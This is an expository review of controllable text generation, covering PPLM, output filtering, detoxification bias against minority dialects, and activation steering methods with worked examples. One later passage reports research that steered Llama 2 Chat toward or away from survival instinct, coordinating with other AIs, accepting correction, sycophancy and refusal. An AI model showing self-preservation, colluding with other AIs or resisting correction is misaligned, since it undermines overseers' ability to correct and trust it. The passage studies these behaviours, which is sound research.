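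| | GPT-2 medium (2020) | GPT-2 Large (2021) | DeepMind model (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 million | 774 million | 1.4 billion |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Tokens to draw from | 10 most likely | nucleus, $p$ = 0.9 | nucleus, $p$ = 0.9 |
| Score without PPLM | 0.48 (GPT-2 small) | 0.520 | 0.44 |
| Score with PPLM | 0.17 | 0.518 | 0.25 |

The 2020 result overstates PPLM's improvement, because PPLM had only 10 chances per prompt to produce something toxic while plain GPT-2 had 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's score of 0.17 over 10 continuations would mean a risk of about 1.8% per continuation and a score of 0.37 over 25. This is an upper limit, because when the risk varies between prompts, many of the extra toxic continuations come from prompts that have already produced one. PPLM's comparable score therefore lies between 0.17 and 0.37, and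 the difference in the number of continuations may account for up to two thirds of the apparent improvement.

PPLM also drew only from the 10 most likely tokens, so a swearword ranked eleventh could not appear, with or without the classifier. Gehman and colleagues did not report how plain GPT-2 performs under that restriction. Model size hardly matters for the baseline, though, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium both scored 0.47 on non-toxic prompts in a separate check.

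Liu and colleagues gave all methods 25 continuations and the same sampling rule, which makes their comparison fairer. They tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so chance can't explain the missing effect. A small step size can't explain it either, since theirs was 0.20, ten times the one used in 2020. But they had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit the larger model, and they chose the step size and number of updates using only twenty prompts.

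In the DeepMind study, PPLM worked on a larger model with 25 continuations and nucleus sampling, so the likeliest reasons for its failure on GPT-2 Large are the retrained classifier and the choice of settings. Sumanth Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, took part in the DeepMind study, and his experience may have helped with the tuning. The drop in score from 0.44 to 0.25 is probably the best estimate of what PPLM achieves when it is well tuned. In the same study, PPLM was much less effective on toxic prompts, lowering the score only from 0.87 to 0.76.

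### Filtering complete continuations

Welbl and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rejection sampling with a limit of four attempts. Their program generates a continuation and scores it with a separate toxicity classifier. It keeps the text if the score is below 0.01 and otherwise tries again. If all four attempts fail, it returns the lowest-scoring one. They compared this method with PPLM and with training the model from scratch on a web corpus without its more toxic documents. The strictest version of that corpus kept only 22% of the documents.

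| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Filtering up to four continuations | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and filtering of continuations | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Filtered training data and filtering of continuations | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Filtering the output worked much better than PPLM and at most quadrupled the computation needed to generate text, whereas PPLM had taken 70 times as long as plain GPT-2 in the 2020 test. A typical non-toxic prompt would extremely rarely produce four toxic continuations in a row, so most of the remaining failures must come from prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text, or from disagreements between the filter's classifier and Perspective, which did the final scoring.

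To find out what such low scores mean, Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations for each method. They included extra texts with high Perspective scores and corrected the averages for this. The raters agreed that the controlled models were less toxic on average, and found the text about as grammatical and easy to understand as before, with differences of no more than four percentage points.

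But among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the share that people considered toxic fell as control became stronger, and after the strongest measures people considered most of them harmless. This is expected if a method removes real toxicity but not the classifier's errors. For example, if Perspective flags 20 toxic and 5 harmless texts in every thousand, and control removes 19 of the toxic ones, five of the six remaining flags are wrong. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

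The length limit causes errors too. Cutting every continuation at 20 tokens can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier then treats as an insult. Longer texts that ended with a complete sentence gave similar overall results, and Perspective's scores for them tended to be closer to the human ratings. A difference between 0.05 and 0.01 may still have little to do with toxicity as people perceive it.

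### Text by and about minorities

Welbl and colleagues also tested how well the detoxified models predicted text about different groups of people. The models trained on filtered data became worse at predicting all of it, but by different amounts. The original model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, prediction worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white speakers.

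These results concern models trained on filtered data. With the output filter, the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by a similar 0.09 to 0.13 for all groups. That seems reassuring, but Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can hardly detect a biased filter. If a filter accepts every text of $n$ tokens with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token can rise by at most

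$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about women would therefore add no more than 0.09 to the loss on a 50-token text, so small differences in loss don't show that a filter treats groups equally.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested the guided decoding methods more directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic text to GPT-2 medium, and measured perplexity on human-written tweets. Some were in African-American English and had equivalents in White-aligned English, and another thousand were non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

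| Tweets | GPT-2 alone | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, African-American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, minority identity terms | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

The perplexity increase in the first row is intended, since a detoxified model should assign toxic text a lower probability. The increases in the other rows are side effects, and they were largest for tweets containing identity terms. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on those tweets, compared with 2.1 on ordinary non-toxic ones. Xu and colleagues also report a disproportionate increase for African-American English, but this depends on the measure. The absolute increase was much larger than for White-aligned English, but PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.2, nearly the same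 factor as for White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues found that the perplexity gap between dialects widened as they increased GeDi's control strength. Without control, perplexity was 3.1 times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With increasing control, the ratio rose to 11.1, then 25.9 and finally 384.5. GeDi's normal strength is far higher than any of these settings and made perplexity almost infinite. However, perplexity exaggerates the practical effect of such a method, because a single word that the method rules out can greatly raise the perplexity of a whole tweet.

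Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare generated text. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked for 30 more tokens. They added to the comparison an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten continuations. Every method produced less toxic text than plain GPT-2, and all except further training produced less fluent text. Continuations were consistently worse for prompts in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often with those prompts as with White-aligned ones. A few of the unfavorable judgments may have arisen because the researchers had trained the methods on online comments rather than tweets.

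The bias probably comes from the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the words for those groups with toxicity. The DExperts guides and Welbl and colleagues' output filter learned from the same collection of comments, so they may well have the same bias, although Xu and colleagues tested neither.

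Classifiers can also mismeasure toxicity across dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the toxicity probability of their original model was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Training on filtered data lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects for either model.

### Fluency and control strength

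In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) ran PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts at a range of strengths to steer text toward positive sentiment from two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". For all four methods, fluency fell as the text became more positive. Along the linear part of each curve, each ten-percentage-point increase in positivity raised perplexity by about 14 points for PPLM, 8 for GeDi, 7 for FUDGE and 6 for DExperts. Liu and colleagues had plotted a similar trade-off between toxicity and perplexity for DExperts.

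Gu and colleagues blame a weakness that boosted word lists share: the control is just as strong where the attribute doesn't fit. In one of their examples, PPLM was used to steer GPT-2 toward the topic of the military, and the output described the potato as one of the first weapons of war. Just before that phrase, none of the words that were likely under GPT-2 alone related to the military.

Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength at each position by a factor $f$. In its simpler version,

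$$f = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

where $W$ is a list of words that express the attribute and $\tau$ is a threshold. After "The service was" in the toy case, the listed words "great" and "fine" have a combined probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 would double the strength. At a position where they have only 0.01, the strength would fall to 4% of its normal value. With this factor, ten more points of positivity cost PPLM about 6 points of perplexity and FUDGE about 2. The best settings still made only 58% to 65% of the continuations positive, and two openings are a narrow basis for a general claim.

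### The 2026 re-test

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 older systems on the same openings and scored them with the same classifiers. They tested control of sentiment, topic and required keywords, but not toxicity. They found 44 papers on these kinds of control in a large archive, but only 10 came with usable code and models. They averaged the results of three classifiers because relying on a single one could change the ranking.

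For six systems, published results on the same openings were available for comparison. The sentiment results below are the percentages of texts with the intended sentiment. Prior CTG and DisCup learn vectors to place in front of the prompt, and BOLT optimizes values that it adds to the logits for each text.

| System | Published | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| DExperts | 95.4 | 50.5 |
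| DisCup | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | 52.1 | 65.2 |

DExperts' score probably fell so far because of a mistake in the re-test. Lorandi and Belz list its control strength as α = 0, at which the experts have no influence and the program simply samples from GPT-2. Its score of 50.5% is what one would expect from an uncontrolled model on neutral openings. Including two topic results, they found a correlation of only 0.31 between published and re-tested scores, but without DExperts it is 0.74. Published scores are therefore a better guide than the study suggests, though seven results are too few to be sure.

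GeDi still ranks above PPLM. Across all the openings, GeDi scored 91.2% for sentiment and 84.0% for topic, compared with 73.8% and 72.1% for PPLM. The topic gap would probably have been wider if both had been tested on the same topics, because PPLM was tested only on science and technology, where the systems generally did best. The published advantage of DExperts over GeDi remains untested.

The top system for sentiment depended on the scoring method. Prior CTG led narrowly with an average of 92.6%, but one of the three classifiers came from its own developers. By majority vote of the classifiers, GeDi came first with 97.4%. CAT-PAW scored below PPLM on both sentiment and topic. Gu and colleagues' claim could still hold, because it concerned the trade-off over many control strengths, while Lorandi and Belz ran each system at only one. For sentiment, they also gave CAT-PAW a step size one-fifth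 of PPLM's.

Success at controlling two attributes at once was much lower than the average across the two. Prior CTG averaged 75.2% across sentiment and topic, but got both right in only 53.9% of its texts.

Lorandi and Belz also prompted two instruction-tuned models from 2023. Given a plain request, Llama 2 70B Chat wrote text with the right sentiment 90.7% of the time, nearly as often as the best specialized systems, which used versions of GPT-2. It wrote on the right topic only 55.6% of the time, far behind GeDi. Adding two examples to the request lowered both scores.

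## Adding a direction to the activations, 2022 and 2023

PPLM computed a new change to GPT-2's activations for every token. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that they could often compute one vector in advance, called a steering vector, and add it to the activations whenever the model ran.

The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word embeddings can solve analogies. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2016, Larsen and colleagues, and separately Tom White, found directions for smiling inside image generators. Adding such a direction to the internal vector for a face makes the generated face smile.

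Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tried to make the smallest GPT-2 model reproduce a chosen sentence, starting from an empty prompt. For each sentence $x$ they took a random vector $z$ of 768 numbers, added it to the activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

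GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. The sentences came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, 64 from each. When the researchers added the vector at the sixth or seventh of the model's 12 layers, GPT-2 reproduced the sentences perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. Adding it only at the first position still gave a score above 99.

The vectors could recover sentences partly because they had enough room to store them. A vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while the researchers estimated that a 128-word sentence takes up about 900. But recovery also depended on what GPT-2 had learned about language, since the vectors recovered strings of random tokens less well than real sentences.

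Subramani and colleagues also used the vectors to change a sentence's sentiment. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive review sentences and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. When they added this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" at a strength of 1.5, the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting it from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" at the same strength produced a loop about bitter taste, and a strength of 2 produced "the taste is unpleasant". The method matched several models built for this kind of rewriting, though the best ones did much better. It also had to run gradient descent for every sentence it rewrote, which the 2023 methods avoid.

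### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering assumes that a direction has roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. An activation $h$ is then approximately a weighted sum:

$$h \approx \sum_k c_k d_k$$

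Here $d_k$ is the direction of concept $k$, and $c_k$ measures how strongly that concept is present. Adding $\alpha d_k$ raises $c_k$ by $\alpha$ without changing the other weights. Park and colleagues formally defined the hypothesis in 2023. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates one condition of their definition as requiring that adding an attribute's direction make the attribute more probable.

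*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims, that activations are sums of concept directions and that a linear formula can read each concept back out. The paper proves that the number of concepts a model can store this way may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, however, the directions can't all be at right angles. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which models use nearly perpendicular directions that interfere with each other somewhat. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1, adding ten units of one also moves the activations one unit along the other. Strong steering can therefore have side effects even if the hypothesis is true.

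Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. *Beyond the Black Box* cites probes that recover places and dates, and one that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Later work found features that don't fit a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Probes show that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it, which steering tests.

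### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Four methods from 2023 obtain their vectors from ordinary text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked on truthfulness. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a family of techniques for reading and controlling concepts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied steering to chat models. The basic recipe has five steps:

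1. Write inputs that differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible, such as "Love" and "Hate", or the same question with two opposite answers.
2. Run the model on each input and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Combine the recorded activations into one direction, $s$.
4. Try several layers and control strengths $\alpha$, and keep the best.
5. During generation, replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha s$ at the chosen positions.

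The usual choice in step 3 is the difference of means, which for $n$ inputs of each kind is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^-$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the positive inputs gave (3, 1) and (5, 2) while the negative ones gave (1, 1) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), so their difference $s$ is (3, 0). The second number, which might represent the topic, cancels out. GeDi and DExperts rely on a similar cancellation when they compare two sets of probabilities.

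One common alternative is to train a probe to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Another is to take the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. Principal component analysis normally ignores whatever all the data points share, so for attributes such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference to make the shared direction count as variation.

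| Method | Data | Direction | Where the program adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | one pair of prompts | plain difference | one layer, from the start of the prompt |
| Inference-Time Intervention | labeled answers, as few as 40 | difference of means | selected attention heads, at every token |
| Representation engineering | usually 5 to 128 inputs | principal component, or a new difference for each input | several layers |
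| Contrastive Activation Addition | hundreds of paired answers | difference of means | one layer, at every position after the prompt |

### How steering relates to boosting words

A steering vector can do the same thing as a list of boosted words. Suppose the program adds $\alpha s$ to the residual stream $x$ at the very end, just before the unembedding matrix. If $\gamma_v$ is the column for token $v$ in that matrix, the token's logit was $u_v = \gamma_v \cdot x$ and now becomes

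$$\gamma_v \cdot (x + \alpha s) = u_v + \alpha \, (\gamma_v \cdot s)$$

The added term doesn't contain $x$, so it is the same in every context. This is weighted decoding with $f(v) = \gamma_v \cdot s$, a fixed bonus or penalty for each token.

In the toy case of "The service was", we assume the vector shifts the four logits by +1, −1, −2 and +0.5 at $\alpha = 1$.

| Next token | Before | Logit shift | Before × $e^{\text{shift}}$ | After |
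|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | +1 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| slow | 0.3 | −1 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| awful | 0.2 | −2 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| fine | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0.330 | 0.257 |

The two positive words now have 89% of the probability, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.39.

The derivation ignores layer normalization, which rescales the stream before the unembedding and makes the size of the shift depend on $x$. The vector also can't reproduce every possible word list, because in the smallest GPT-2 model it has only 768 adjustable numbers for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

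If the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers process the altered stream and their outputs change too. If $\Delta$ is the sum of those changes, the new logit is

$$u_v + \alpha \, (\gamma_v \cdot s) + \gamma_v \cdot \Delta$$

The middle term is still the fixed bonus. The last term depends on the context, because attention and the feed-forward blocks respond differently to the same vector in different texts. Unlike a fixed word list, a vector for positive reviews could in principle make "slow" less likely after "The service was" without penalizing it in a description of slow-cooked lamb.

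Subramani and colleagues' results fit this account. Their vectors reproduced sentences perfectly when added at the middle layers, but scored only 6.72 BLEU when added just before the output. A fixed bonus can favour "desserts" and "bland" but can't specify which comes first. The researchers suggested that methods working on the output, such as DExperts, might therefore improve if they changed hidden states instead. That doesn't follow directly, because the bonuses from the DExperts guides depend on the text so far and change at each position.

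The effect also depends on which positions the program adds the vector to. If it adds the vector only at the start of the prompt, the streams at later positions don't receive $\alpha s$ directly, so they get no fixed bonus. The vector can then affect later tokens only through attention to the altered positions.

### Steering with one pair of prompts

Turner and colleagues' main example of Activation Addition is a wedding vector for GPT-2 XL, the difference between the model's activations for "weddings" and for a blank prompt. They added it to the activations at the start of "I went up to my friend and said" and counted continuations that contained words such as "bride" or "marry". More than 90% did when the vector was added at the sixth layer, which worked best, compared with about 2% without the vector.

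They also measured how the vector changed token probabilities in ordinary web documents. On average, "bride" became about five times as likely and "wedding" almost three times. The tokens "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings, at least doubled in probability. The effect was fairly selective, even though these averages look much like a list of boosted words. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and hardly changed on others. Putting "weddings" before each sentence instead lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

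Turner and colleagues also tested whether the vector acts just like an extra word in the prompt. They added the difference between the raw embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, which had little effect on the tone of the text. Adding the difference between the two words' layer-20 activations instead produced furious insults. The layers between the embeddings and layer 20 had evidently added much of what made the vector work.

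These vectors are large adjustments. The anger vector worked at a strength of 10, where it was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. A random vector of the same length changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. One likely reason is that the method alters only the first few positions, so most of the text keeps its own activations. When the researchers altered the last position of the prompt, the syntax reliably broke down.

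In tests with newer models, Turner and colleagues used a vector from "Love" and "Hate" to make film reviews continue with the opposite sentiment.

| Model and direction | Success without the vector | Success with it | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
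| OPT 6.7B, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The published success rates for FUDGE, the classifier-guided method from 2021, were 55.1% towards positive text and 53.2% towards negative text, at perplexities of 22.7 and 25.1, so steering performed roughly as well. On 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the vector lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and only from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. Comparisons with the other methods are rough, because Turner and colleagues drew tokens from a narrow nucleus ($p$ = 0.3), while the published figures for those methods came from sampling the full distribution.

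The wedding vector hardly affected GPT-2 XL's answers to almost 30,000 general-knowledge questions. Finding a good vector took some trial and error. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had no effect in one test, and a wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced broken sentences. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced nonsense. With a vector made from the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, GPT-2 XL directed visitors to the Vatican, but Llama 13B still directed them to Paris. The anger vector also failed on Llama. The paper's showcase examples are the best of three continuations, so they are better than a typical one.

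### Truthfulness and the choice of direction

Li and colleagues looked for directions in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They trained a probe on each head of LLaMA 7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. The method steers only the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. It adds $\alpha \sigma \theta$ to each head's output, where $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. Scaling by $\sigma$ lets one steering strength, $\alpha$, suit heads whose outputs differ in size.

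The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. With $K = 48$, $\alpha = 15$ and 5% of the questions as data, the score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Fine-tuning on the same data gave 36.1%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave 49.5%, and adding steering raised this to 51.4%. Steering increased perplexity on web text from 8.7 to 11.9. The KL divergence of 0.40 was about the same as in the toy case.

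With half of the questions used as data, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. In Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but perplexity on web text doubled and the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering makes models reply "I have no comment" more often, so the score first rises with steering strength and then falls.

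The same vectors improved results on three other question sets, all multiple-choice, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues didn't claim that steering came close to ensuring truthful answers.

They also compared directions, choosing the best strength for each. A random direction scored 31.2%, the probe's own weights 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat with directions that separate pleasant situations from unpleasant ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, classified the situations most accurately, but adding its direction had little or no effect on the generated text. The difference of means gave the best results overall.

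A likely explanation is that a classifier gives more weight to reliable signals. Suppose an attribute raises two numbers in the activations by 2 each, but the second number also varies a lot for other reasons. A good classifier might give them weights of 2 and 0.2. The difference of means is (2, 2), which is how the activations change when the attribute is present. Moving the activations in the direction of the classifier's weights would barely change the second number.

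Zou and colleagues call their general approach representation engineering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides it into reading a concept from the activations and using that concept to control the model. In their main test of control, Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 Chat more accurate on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. One version ran each question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the two runs' activations to the model's activations, so each question had its own vector. Because a change at one layer affects the next, the program computes and adds the vectors layer by layer.

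| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of Activation Addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Principal component | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The fixed vectors helped only a little. The version with new vectors was much more effective but took more than three times the computation. It resembles classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt, except that the program subtracts activations instead of logits. Zou and colleagues also trained small additions to the weights to imitate its effect. These reached 42.3% and 47.5% with almost no extra computation at inference time, but the model is no longer frozen. Simply asking for truthful answers hadn't improved accuracy. The test uses the probabilities of ready-made answers, so it doesn't measure how any of these methods affect fluency.

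They tried other operations besides addition as well. Projection removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} \, v$$

With $h = (4, 1.5)$ and $v = (3, 0)$, the result is (0, 1.5). Unlike addition, projection always sets the attribute to zero, whatever its starting amount.

### Steering chat models

Panickssery and colleagues combined the single-layer addition of Turner and colleagues with the averaging of Li and colleagues. They used questions with two answers, A and B, one of which showed a certain behaviour. For example, one question asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran each question twice, ending once with A and once with B, so that the two inputs differed by a single token, and recorded the activations at that letter. The difference between the letters themselves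 cancels out in the average as long as A shows the behaviour about as often as B does.

They steered Llama 2 Chat at layer 13, adding or subtracting each vector at every position after the prompt. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 new questions per behaviour. The last two columns give results with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for the behaviour.

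| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No control | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
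| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours. It slightly reduced the seventh, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), although the researchers say the method works consistently for all seven. The vector did better than the system prompt in four cases, and using both did better than the system prompt alone in five. The researchers acknowledge that more effort on the prompts might have narrowed the gap.

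Choosing between two letters is an artificial task, so they also asked the 7-billion-parameter model open questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of 10. Adding the vector raised acceptance of correction from 2.82 to 4.70 and the preference for immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38. Refusal hardly changed, scoring 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 with no vector and 4.62 with the vector added. Larger multipliers made the text visibly worse.

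Fine-tuning on the same questions usually changed the open answers more than steering did. For example, it raised the survival instinct score from 4.75 to 8.86, while steering raised it only to 5.66. But fine-tuning lowered the sycophancy score from 0.58 to zero, while steering raised it to 1.26. Vectors extracted from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, so chat training had left some of these directions largely intact.

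Panickssery and colleagues report that steering had only a minimal effect on general ability. They tested this with questions from MMLU, a broad exam, reduced to two options each. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which gave the lowest result, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

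The added vector is also the same regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of the method, because the same $\alpha$ can lead to different behaviour in different contexts. If one prompt puts the activation at 0 along the refusal direction and another puts it at 3, adding 2 gives 2 and 5. Boosted word lists have a similar weakness.

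### Cost per token

Deng and Raffel estimate how much computation PPLM needs by counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. With one update per token, PPLM needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or four times the computation of the model alone. But Dathathri and colleagues used 3 to 10 updates per token. Each update adds a forward and a backward pass, so by the same count $m$ updates take $3m + 1$ times the model's own computation, or 10 to 31 times. The measured slowdowns were even larger, at 50 to 70 times.

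Adding a steering vector to one layer of GPT-2 XL takes 1,600 additions per token, while the model's forward pass takes about 3 billion operations. Activation Addition requires even less computation because it alters only the start of the prompt. Once the program has cached the keys and values for those positions, later tokens need no extra computation.

The vector has to be extracted only once. Activation Addition does this with one forward pass for each of its two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues extracted a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

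Li and colleagues' method adds a constant to each layer that stays the same at every token, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms, the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output. The method then needs no extra computation when the model runs. Li and colleagues released an edited version of Llama 2 7B with this change built in, so its control strength is fixed.

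## Trained vectors, learned features and the comparison with prompting, 2024 to 2026

Computing a difference-of-means vector requires example texts for each attribute, and the program adds the same amount of the vector whatever the activations already contain. From 2024, researchers looked for other ways to find directions and to decide how far to move activations along them. They also began to compare steering systematically with prompting, a comparison the first steering papers had made only in passing.

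### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds directions in a model's activations without labeled examples. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

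where $x$ is the activation, $z$ the list of features, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ a function that sets small values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero features. The autoencoders in their main tests have about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. A language model usually labels each feature afterwards, from examples of text in which it is active. Feature $f$ also has its own row $d_f$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and this row can serve as a steering vector.

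Anthropic drew wide attention to these features in May 2024. Its researchers had found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. The company also briefly opened a steered version to the public, and that version's answers kept returning to the bridge whatever the subject.

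This technique, clamping, replaces the feature's value $z_f$ with a chosen value $\alpha$ and reconstructs the activation. It then adds back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, so that the autoencoder's inaccuracies don't alter the text as well. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping is therefore activation addition with a strength that depends on the feature's current value. At $\alpha = 5$, the program adds $5d_f$ where the feature is absent and $2d_f$ where its value is already 3.

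Later in 2024, Anthropic evaluated feature steering using 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering changed the model's answers with little loss of general ability, but stronger steering made the model less capable. Some features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's age bias. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, which is not always a good guide to the effect of amplifying it.

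### Directions trained on the desired output

Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent to find a separate vector for each sentence. A supervised steering vector applies the same idea to an attribute. The developer collects responses that show the attribute and searches for the one vector $w$ that makes them most probable when the program adds it at every position:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h_i \leftarrow h_i + w)$$

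Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $h_i$ the activation at position $i$. The model's weights stay fixed.

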